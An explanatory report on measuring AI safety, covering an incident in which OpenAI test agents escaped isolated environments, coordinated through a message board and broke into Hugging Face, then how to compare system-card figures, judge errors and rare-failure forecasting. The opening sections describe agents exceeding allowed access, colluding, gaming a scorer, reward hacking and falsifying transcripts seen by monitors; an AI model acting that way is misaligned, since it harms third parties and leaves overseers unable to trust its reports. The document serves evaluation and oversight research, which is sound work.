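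Database editors must also decide what counts as one incident. About 700 agents took part in the breach at Hugging Face and ran code on 41 servers, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. A database could reasonably count all of this as one incident, the same as a chatbot's embarrassing reply. The totals are therefore poor evidence of a trend in harm, but individual incidents can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for.

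### What did the Hugging Face break-in reveal?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be solving ExploitGym's hacking puzzles, each alone in an isolated virtual computer. Their one permitted link to the outside was Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages. OpenAI's technical report says that agents in earlier training runs began leaving each other notes there in May, then used a security flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had found new ways to communicate and get out.

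The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the events with help from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems by exploiting flaws in the site's software and using passwords and keys that its users had accidentally exposed. They also downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

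OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so at most a few percent of them attacked Hugging Face. A test that ran each agent separately could have missed the danger, because it came from their cooperation. One agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some agents refused to take part, but the others could carry on without them. Misbehaviour rates are usually calculated as if every run were independent, but these agents influenced one another.

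The tests also put the agents under unusual pressure. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 puzzles, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the puzzles but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A shorter test with solvable tasks would have made the same models look much safer.

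Scores on ExploitGym would not have exposed the problem. Within hours, many agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

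The agents also tried to falsify the records that testers rely on. They developed a way to appear to have run one command when they had run another, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI, however, reported that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the disagreement matters for every test in which a judge reads a transcript.

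OpenAI's later investigation found that its training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI found this pattern by searching records it already had, so it could have found it earlier.

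Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. The people who could have prevented the break-in already had evidence but didn't recognise its importance, so better tests would not have fixed the problem.

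During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into another customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it to launch part of their attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's Mythos 5 also attacked real systems that year, during AISI's July evaluation. Testers had mostly studied such attacks in simulations.

### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, based on retrospective testing, the company believes its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. The agents had none of those safeguards. OpenAI had switched some off to measure the models' full hacking ability, and its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests.

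OpenAI supports the claim with three kinds of evidence in its technical report. The filters that block dangerous cyber requests would have flagged the agents' high-risk work on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran auto-review, Codex's check on risky commands, on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

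This evidence makes it likely that customers would have been much safer than the test results alone suggest, but it doesn't establish that the safeguards would have prevented the break-in. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to find the exposed credentials. Seven agents would have had much less help from each other, so they might well have failed, but we can't tell from OpenAI's experiments. The agents had also shown that they could find gaps in security controls, and replaying old records can't show how they would have responded to being blocked.

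OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also claims that the company's current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitor used in its investigation. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. An early alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the staff on call let the test continue.

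OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules address what went wrong in July more directly than OpenAI's product safeguards do, because they apply to models that customers never see.

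## When can figures from two periods be compared?

The companies that publish system cards advise against tracking progress by comparing figures from successive cards. In Astra's card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders, datasets and tests change over time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* and its successor, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, contain much the same warning.

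Comparing figures from two periods can suggest progress where there was none if the method of measurement changed in between. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, estimates that 0.056% of the model's answers in ordinary ChatGPT use, or 560 in a million, would break the company's harassment policy. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 86 in a million, an apparent fall of 85%. But in July OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 through the same simulation as Sol and found no statistically significant difference in harassment between the two models. OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since April that it could not fairly check its old forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release.

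### What changes between system cards

Astra's card contains an example of most of the changes that can break a series.

| What OpenAI changed | Example | Effect on a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Retired a test | It dropped two prompt-injection tests that recent models had saturated | The old series ends |
| Substituted a harder test | It introduced "Production Benchmarks", built from difficult real conversations, after its standard tests became relatively saturated | Scores fall although no model has become worse |
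| Re-measured older models | It takes their scores from the latest version of each model | The baseline can differ from the figure at launch |
| Widened a definition | It now tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour instead of 6 | More behaviour can count as a failure |
| Updated a test after release | Sol's rate of trying to get round a blocked command went from 5% to 7.3% | One model has two official scores |
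| Corrected a mistake | It revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health test, 19 days after release because of a misconfiguration | Anyone who copied the first scores has the wrong ones |

Many of these changes happen because models saturate the old test. OpenAI's Connectors test hides instructions in the output of tools that an agent uses. GPT-5.1 withstood 64.9% of these attacks, GPT-5.2 97.1% and GPT-5.4 99.8%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100.0%, so the test could no longer show whether Sol was an improvement. OpenAI retired it together with a second test, Search and Function-Calling, although Sol had still failed 9% of the second test in July. A final score for Astra on that test would have helped readers connect the old series to the new one.

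The wider definition of misbehaviour makes it hard to tell how Astra compares with models older than Sol. In April, OpenAI found severity-3 misbehaviour in 0.01% of the coding tasks it replayed with GPT-5.5. Astra's rate in September was 0.063%, about six times as high. Some of the difference may be real, since Sol overstepped more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI compared them directly in July. But OpenAI had changed its monitor and categories in the meantime, and the July card describes its severity levels as "similar but not directly comparable" to earlier ones. To find out whether Astra is better or worse than GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.5 on Astra's test.

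A new scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Long answers have more chances to satisfy HealthBench's criteria, so in April OpenAI began to subtract points for long answers and add some for short ones. Of the five models in the April card, GPT-5.1 has the highest score before the adjustment, at 64.2, but the lowest after it, at 50.9, because its answers averaged more than 4,200 characters. OpenAI recalculated the older scores, so the models within that card are comparable. Comparing GPT-5.5's adjusted 56.5 with GPT-5.1's unadjusted 64.2 would make performance appear to decline, although the adjusted score rose from 50.9 to 56.5.

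Names can also mislead. In July, OpenAI merged its separate tests for hate and harassment, which ended both series. It also renamed its "violence" test "gore" without changing the test, so one continuous series looks like two. Conversely, one model name can cover several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists GPT-5.5 Instant three times, as launched and after updates in May and June. Such updates can matter a great deal. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

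### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when two attack success rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another. They all work at Microsoft. They treat a published rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the chance that a model will help with a harmful request of a certain kind when an attacker has certain means. A comparison is sound if it meets two conditions:

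- **Conceptual coherence.** The two underlying quantities must be ones that it makes sense to compare.
- **Measurement validity.** Each test must measure its quantity accurately.

One analogy is a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Doctors would reject the comparison however many patients took part, because more people die in three years than in two. A red-team study can make the same mistake without anyone noticing, because both results are called "attack success rate".

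To state precisely what they are measuring, testers need to specify what counts as a harmful answer, which population of requests they care about, what the attacker can do, and how they combine attempts into a rate. OpenAI changed the conditions when it tested whether GPT-5.6 would overwrite a user's files. In the tests reported in earlier system cards, it had given models extra cautionary instructions, but it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. The GPT-5.6 scores therefore describe the model alone, without the instructions that contributed to the older scores.

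Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a published study of two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. An established attack, GCG, appends a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request, and it succeeded on 31% of requests. A newer attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. It succeeded on 89% of requests, and the study concluded that the newer attack was more effective.

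But the study collected only one answer per request for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, it collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, picked the most promising of the 392, and counted a success if that answer was harmful. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try will get at least one 98% of the time. The 31% estimates how often a single answer is harmful and the 89% estimates how often the worst of 392 is, so the difference between them can't show which attack is better.

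Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone produces harmful answers. They drew 49 answers per request at each randomness setting. The chance that any one answer was harmful stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, while the chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful rose steadily with randomness. They also sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to a small version of Llama 2, took 50 answers to each, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on this model with about as many tries, though with a different judge. Much of the apparent power of those jailbreaks may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

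The same 160 requests show how a test can fail the validity condition. They were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that learned to refuse all ten would score better without being safer. Similarly, OpenAI's grader counted the permitted translations as hateful content, which left GPT-5.5 with a score of 86.8% against GPT-5.4's 94.3%.

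Running the same test on both models removes many of these problems but doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. For example, a newer model may recognise the test more often, and the judge may misjudge the two models in different ways.

### How a judge's mistakes distort a trend

A judge can miss real failures or raise false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues combine its recall, or true positive rate (TPR), with its false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), to give the rate that testers should expect to see:

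observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving this equation for the true rate gives the correction for false alarms in ChatGPT's traffic figures. The equation also shows how a judge's errors can distort a trend. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01, and the true failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5%. In 10,000 answers, the old model fails 200 times. The judge catches 180 of these failures and wrongly flags 98 acceptable answers, so the observed rate is 2.8%. The new model fails 50 times. The judge catches 45 of these failures and wrongly flags about 100 acceptable answers, so the observed rate is 1.4%. The true rate falls to a quarter of its earlier value, but the observed rate only halves, and more than two thirds of the new model's recorded failures are false alarms.

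If developers kept improving the model, the observed rate would approach 1% and stop there because of the judge's limited accuracy, even though it would look like a limit on the model's safety.

Testers can correct for the judge's errors if they know its error rates, but small mistakes in those rates matter when failures are rare. In this example, assuming an FPR of 0.8% gives a threefold improvement, while assuming 1.2% gives a more than sixfold one. Measuring the FPR closely enough to tell these two rates apart would take nearly 10,000 hand-checked acceptable answers.

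A developer can also create a false trend by improving the judge. If the true failure rate stayed at 2% while a better judge cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.2%, the observed rate would fall from 2.8% to 2.0%. To compare the two periods, the developer has to grade the old model's answers again with the new judge. Google DeepMind cites its efforts to reduce false positives and negatives as one reason its results are not comparable with those in earlier model cards.

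The judge can also make different kinds of errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the observed rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of the second model's harmless ones. They also cite a study in which the choice of judge determined which of two Claude models looked safer. A rule-based judge recorded attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT recorded 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

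OpenAI suspected an error of this kind in April. GPT-5.5 appeared to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4 in replayed conversations, but OpenAI thought that removing personal details from the conversations might be causing more false alarms for one model than for the other.

A model's misbehaviour can also become harder to recognise without becoming less common. OpenAI tested its April monitor on 21 real transcripts that its staff had graded as severity 3, and the monitor rated them severity 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. It did the same for 63 borderline transcripts 69% of the time. If an old model's misbehaviour all resembled the first set and a new model misbehaved as often but always in borderline ways, the number of severe flags would fall by about 29%.

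Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and a model counts as having failed if the judge flags any of 15 attempts. A model that never did anything wrong would then be counted as failing on 14% of goals. OpenAI noted in July that with many attempts, its grader has to be robust as well as its model, and it expected results to vary more.

### Tests made from an old model's failures

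Developers often build tests from cases that their current models get wrong, as OpenAI did with its Production Benchmarks. Such tests are efficient for finding remaining weaknesses, but they are biased against the models whose failures were used to build them.

Suppose an old model and a new model each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, with no failures in common. Each passes 90%, so they are equally safe on these prompts. If the developer builds a test from the 100 prompts the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%. These scores suggest a large improvement only because the test leaves out all 100 prompts that the new model fails.

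Real models share many weaknesses, so the bias is usually smaller than this. Chance can also obscure it. If a model fails at random one time in ten on every prompt, it will pass about 90% of its recorded failures on a second run. Retesting an old model can therefore suggest an improvement even though the model hasn't changed.

In the fixed set of prompts that OpenAI describes as "designed to jailbreak earlier models", Sol refused 10.3% of the severe biology requests and Astra refused 98.2%. On the severe requests in OpenAI's separate biology refusal test, Sol answered safely 94.3% of the time and Astra 99.8%. The direction of the change is credible because Astra did better on both tests. But Sol failed about 90% of the time on one test and 6% on the other, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the prompts. The choice of prompts designed to beat earlier models may not explain the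 whole difference between the tests, since jailbreaks are harder to resist than ordinary requests.

The bias may also affect how the two older models compare. On the prompts about high-risk biology, Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 11.5%, although OpenAI had found in July that they were about equally robust to multi-turn jailbreaks. Sol may really be weaker against this type of prompt, or the attackers that wrote the prompts may have practised more on Sol.

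When OpenAI replaces Astra, it will presumably collect prompts that Astra fails, so Astra will score much lower than 98.2% on the new set. If every developer worked this way, each new model could score higher than its predecessor in its own system card even if none were safer than the last.

A fairer test would pool the failures of both models. In the example with 1,000 prompts, this test would have 200 prompts, and each model would pass half. But testers would have to search for the new model's failures as hard as they did for the old one's, and they often have only days before a release. A random sample of requests would also avoid the bias, though it would have to be very large to contain many failures.

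### What repairs are available, and what do they cost?

The most useful way to make figures from two periods comparable is to run the old model on the new test. OpenAI does this for the models in its tables, so its comparison of Astra with Sol is much stronger than one between figures from two separate system cards. When it updated several alignment tests on 22 September, it ran both models again. Sol's rate of attacking the bait in the hacking test rose from 55.4% to 59.6%, and Astra's stayed at zero.

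Rerunning the models preserved the ranking but sometimes changed the size of the gap. In the test with a disabled search tool, OpenAI first reported that Sol left out the problem ten times as often as Astra. An appendix from 29 September gives rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly 50. The update to the test probably accounts for much of the change. It is therefore safe to conclude that Astra reports this problem more honestly than Sol, but the factor of ten depends on the version of the test.

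This fix requires the developer to keep old models running. It also doesn't remove the bias that comes from choosing prompts because the old model failed on them. Because OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, its September figures for Sol may be for a somewhat different system from the one it released in July.

Another way to keep figures comparable is to use the same test under the same conditions. AISI does this to track the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested exceeded even this faster trend.

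AISI acknowledges that its token limit understates what current models can do. In other experiments it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it finds that models would probably still improve with more. A fixed set of tasks also becomes too easy as models improve. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length. Its series is therefore consistent, but it represents attackers with an unrealistically small token budget and can register little further improvement.

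A fixed test should also be private, because models may see a public one in training. OpenAI suspects this has inflated scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on it, but succeeded on at most 5.5% of an internal version built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so exposure in training may not explain the whole gap. However, outsiders can't check the quality of a private test.

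Developers who have to replace a test can run the old and new versions side by side for at least one generation. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, whose card includes both the old prompt-injection tests and the newer ones based on GPT-Red. Running both takes extra work, and the overlap has to begin before the old test saturates. GPT-5.5 and Sol both got perfect scores on Connectors, so those scores can't be used to link either model to the new series.

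The easiest fix is to publish version numbers for the model, the test and the judge, along with the number of attempts. OpenAI's change log for Astra is a good start, though its HealthBench entry omits the scores it replaced. Publishing the prompts as well would let others repeat the test, but it would also help attackers and let other developers train on the prompts.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model. They also point out that most faulty comparisons can't be repaired unless the testers kept detailed records. If a developer stores every answer, a better judge can grade the old and new models together years later.

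### Can results from different tests be chained?

When no single test covers both the oldest and the newest model, analysts can chain two comparisons through a model that was given both tests. Suppose an old model fails 20% of test A and its successor fails 10%. The developer then switches to a harder test B, on which the successor fails 30% and the newest model 15%. The oldest model's 20% and the newest model's 15% can't be compared directly because they come from different tests. But the failure rate halved on each test, and multiplying the two ratios gives a fourfold fall.

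The calculation assumes that the newest model would also have halved the failure rate on test A, from 10% to 5%. That could easily be false. If test A contains plain harmful requests, test B contains disguised ones, and the developer trained the newest model only to recognize disguised requests, its failure rate on test A might still be 10%. The improvement since the oldest model would then be twofold, not fourfold, for plain requests, and unknown for disguised ones, since the oldest model was never run on test B.

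OpenAI's overlapping tests for GPT-5.6 suggest that the ratio between two models' failure rates on one test often doesn't hold on another. Luna did better than Sol on GPT-Red's indirect attacks but slightly worse on the old Search and Function-Calling test, where it failed 10.3% of the time against Sol's 9.0%.

Google DeepMind's model cards give changes from one model to the next, so readers comparing models further apart have little choice but to add those changes together. The measure of unjustified refusals rose by 0.8% from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and by another 0.25% from there to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind revised its tests in between, so the sum of about 1% is not a reliable measure of the rise over two generations.

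A long chain also compounds any bias that its links share. If a developer builds each new test from the previous model's failures, and this makes the newer model look 20% better than it is, then five generations without any progress will look like a 2.5-fold improvement. A developer that had kept the oldest model could avoid the chain by running the oldest and newest models on the same test, preferably one that wasn't built from either model's failures.

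## How large must a change be before the data can show it?

Running two models on the same test avoids many false comparisons, but luck still affects the scores. A model's answers vary from run to run, and the tasks in a test are only a sample of the tasks that could have been included. Statisticians call the resulting variation in scores sampling error. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, notes that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

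### How sure can we be that severe flags fell?

When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, its monitor raised 73 flags at severity 3 or above for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra. Another 54,218 similar tasks would have produced somewhat different counts. If rare events happen independently, their count typically varies by about its square root. Sol's 73 could easily have been 65 or 81, and Astra's 34 could have been 28 or 40.

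A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If analysts calculated one for each of many studies, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For the ratio of two small counts *a* and *b* from equally many tasks, a standard approximation is

(*a*/*b*) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)).

The ratio of 34 to 73 is 0.47, and the formula gives an interval from 0.31 to 0.70. The reported fall is therefore 53%, but the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 30% to 69%. If the two models were equally prone to severe misbehaviour, a gap this large would arise by chance only about twice in 10,000 comparisons, so luck almost certainly doesn't explain the fall.

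This interval covers only sampling error. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that confidence intervals and significance tests don't account for systematic measurement errors, which can be much larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's replay-based forecasts with what happened after release. For every 100,000 conversations, OpenAI had predicted 1.7 cases of GPT-5.4 using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because the simulation differed from the real product, which a larger sample would not have fixed. Comparing two models in the same simulator is safer, because an error that affects both rates by the same factor cancels out of their ratio.

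Rates of misbehaviour in real use also drift. For the median type, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions caused some of this variation. A difference between two months of real use may therefore be ordinary variation, even if it is too large to be sampling error.

### What would a paired analysis need?

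The interval from 0.31 to 0.70 treats the two counts as independent, but both models ran the same tasks. Some tasks probably make any model more likely to misbehave, so a sample with many of them raises both counts. A paired analysis removes this shared effect by looking at the tasks on which only one model misbehaved.

The monitor flagged Sol on 73 tasks and Astra on 34, but an analyst also needs to know how many tasks it flagged for both models, which these totals don't show. If there was no overlap, the interval is the same as one that ignores overlap. If the monitor flagged both models on 20 tasks, the data support a fall of 36% to 66%. If all 34 of Astra's flagged tasks were also among Sol's, the range narrows to 40% to 64%.

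In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, of Anthropic, recommends a paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. Miller points out that pairing helps when the models tend to do poorly on the same questions. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference, as doubling the number of questions would, but without requiring more data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites later work by Wang in which pairing made tests several times more powerful.

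### Why 500 runs can be worth fewer than 500

Related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so the answers aren't independent. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For DROP, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34. The 9,622 questions were therefore only as informative as about 1,000 independent ones.

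If prompts come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* prompts give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. In its supply-chain test, AISI ran each of 100 scenarios five times. With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 runs would give about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the interval around Astra's 29.2% would widen from 25–33% to 22–36%. Sol's 6.3% would still be clearly lower.

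Many published intervals are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error for OpenAI's replay were 40% too small, the data would support a fall of anywhere from 8% to 76%. If it were 60% too small, the data would no longer rule out that nothing had changed. A 60% understatement would require severe flags to come in clusters of about six, for instance from the same project. Analysts can check for such clustering by treating each project as a single unit.

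### Some metrics improve by chance

System cards report dozens of metrics. If 40 of them were measured with some noise and none had really changed, about 20 would still go up and 20 down. Analysts usually call a change statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. About two of the 40 unchanged metrics would pass this test. If the metrics were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false improvement, which a company could then highlight.

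The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 metrics, a result would need a probability below 0.125%. The fall in Astra's severe flags has a probability of about 0.02%, so it passes easily.

Researchers can also commit to their predictions in advance, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. They predicted that replaying conversations would forecast misbehaviour better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but the data did not support this. They also predicted that replaying would beat forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. That result was barely significant (p = 0.047) and would miss the 0.025 threshold that a Bonferroni correction sets for two tests. Readers can make this correction themselves because Williams and colleagues reported both results.

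A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real. OpenAI reports that Astra did worse than Sol at safely handling hateful requests that include images, but that the decline is not significant. Chance could explain the decline, but the result doesn't show that the two models are equally safe. The smaller a test is, the more often it will miss a real decline.

### How many tasks does it take to detect a halving?

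Before running a test, researchers can calculate how many tasks they need. They usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the change is real. To detect a fall from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂, each model needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent tasks. Sol's rate of severe flags was 0.135%. Detecting a halving of that rate takes about 35,000 tasks per model, so OpenAI's 54,218 were enough. But they could reliably reveal only a fall of about 41% or more. A 20% fall would take about 260,000 tasks per model.

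Detecting a change takes far less data when failures are common and the effect is large. OpenAI reports that in the early version of AISI's supply-chain test, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500. The attack rate clearly fell, but with only two attacks after the change, it could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from about 7 to 120.

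Many tests also have too few questions to detect small changes in ordinary scores. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 1,000 questions. In another example, with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Taking more than ten answers lowers it little further, because the test still covers only 198 questions.

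### What does a result of zero show?

If a model fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Neither Sol nor Astra received a severity-4 flag, the grade for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is about one in 18,000. At a million similar tasks a day, that rate would mean about 55 such actions a day, though the true rate could be zero. OpenAI says this alert has only ever gone off by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor. The number of tasks monitored over that time would give a tighter bound. The replay can't show which model is less likely to act on such a plan, because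 both scored zero.

A count of zero can still be informative when the comparison rate is high enough. In Apollo Research's test, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of ordinary runs and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, the second rate is likely below 0.015%, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference.

### Why can't we track catastrophes this way?

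The number of tasks needed grows in proportion to how rare the failure is.

| Old model's failure rate | Tasks per model to detect a halving | Tasks without a failure needed to rule out that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 430 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 300 |
| 1 in 740 (Sol's severe flags) | 35,000 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 470 million | 30 million |

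Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing one is about 10%. For behaviours their method can find, they set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, so a behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 30 of every million conversations could go undetected.

To detect a halving in the rate of any rare failure, testers need enough trials to expect about 47 failures from the old model. If they relied on real catastrophes, about 47 would have to happen before anyone could confirm that the next model was twice as safe. Companies also replace their models every few months, so the count would keep restarting.

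### Can small tests forecast rare failures?

Counting failures wastes information, because a model that would give a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries usually looks the same in a test as one that never would. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer.

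The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, then extrapolates from the ten most dangerous queries in a small test. The highest elicitation probability *p* tends to rise with the number of queries, and −ln *p* shrinks by roughly the same factor each time that number grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries elicits a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should elicit a harmful answer about 2% of the time. A developer could get this warning from a test in which the model never gave a harmful answer.

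Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, the forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. They extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Their small and large sets of queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their methods when the old ones fail.

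A later test, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), had less encouraging results. It applied the method to real users' prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

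They explain that real prompts are a mixture of different kinds, and a small sample can miss the most dangerous kind. In another of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a sample of 891 usually contained at least one. If a kind of prompt is missing from the sample, and the model's responses to the other kinds carry little information about how it will respond to the missing kind, no method can forecast that response. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about each substance from a single instruction, which probably made the queries more alike and the forecasts easier.

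Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. The training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but only by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts, where they used a gentler form of training. They trained only small models, so it is unclear whether the method would work on the largest ones.

Other researchers make rare failures more common, then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and the original model is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is one in 200,000. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that causing many severe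 failures on purpose may itself be dangerous.

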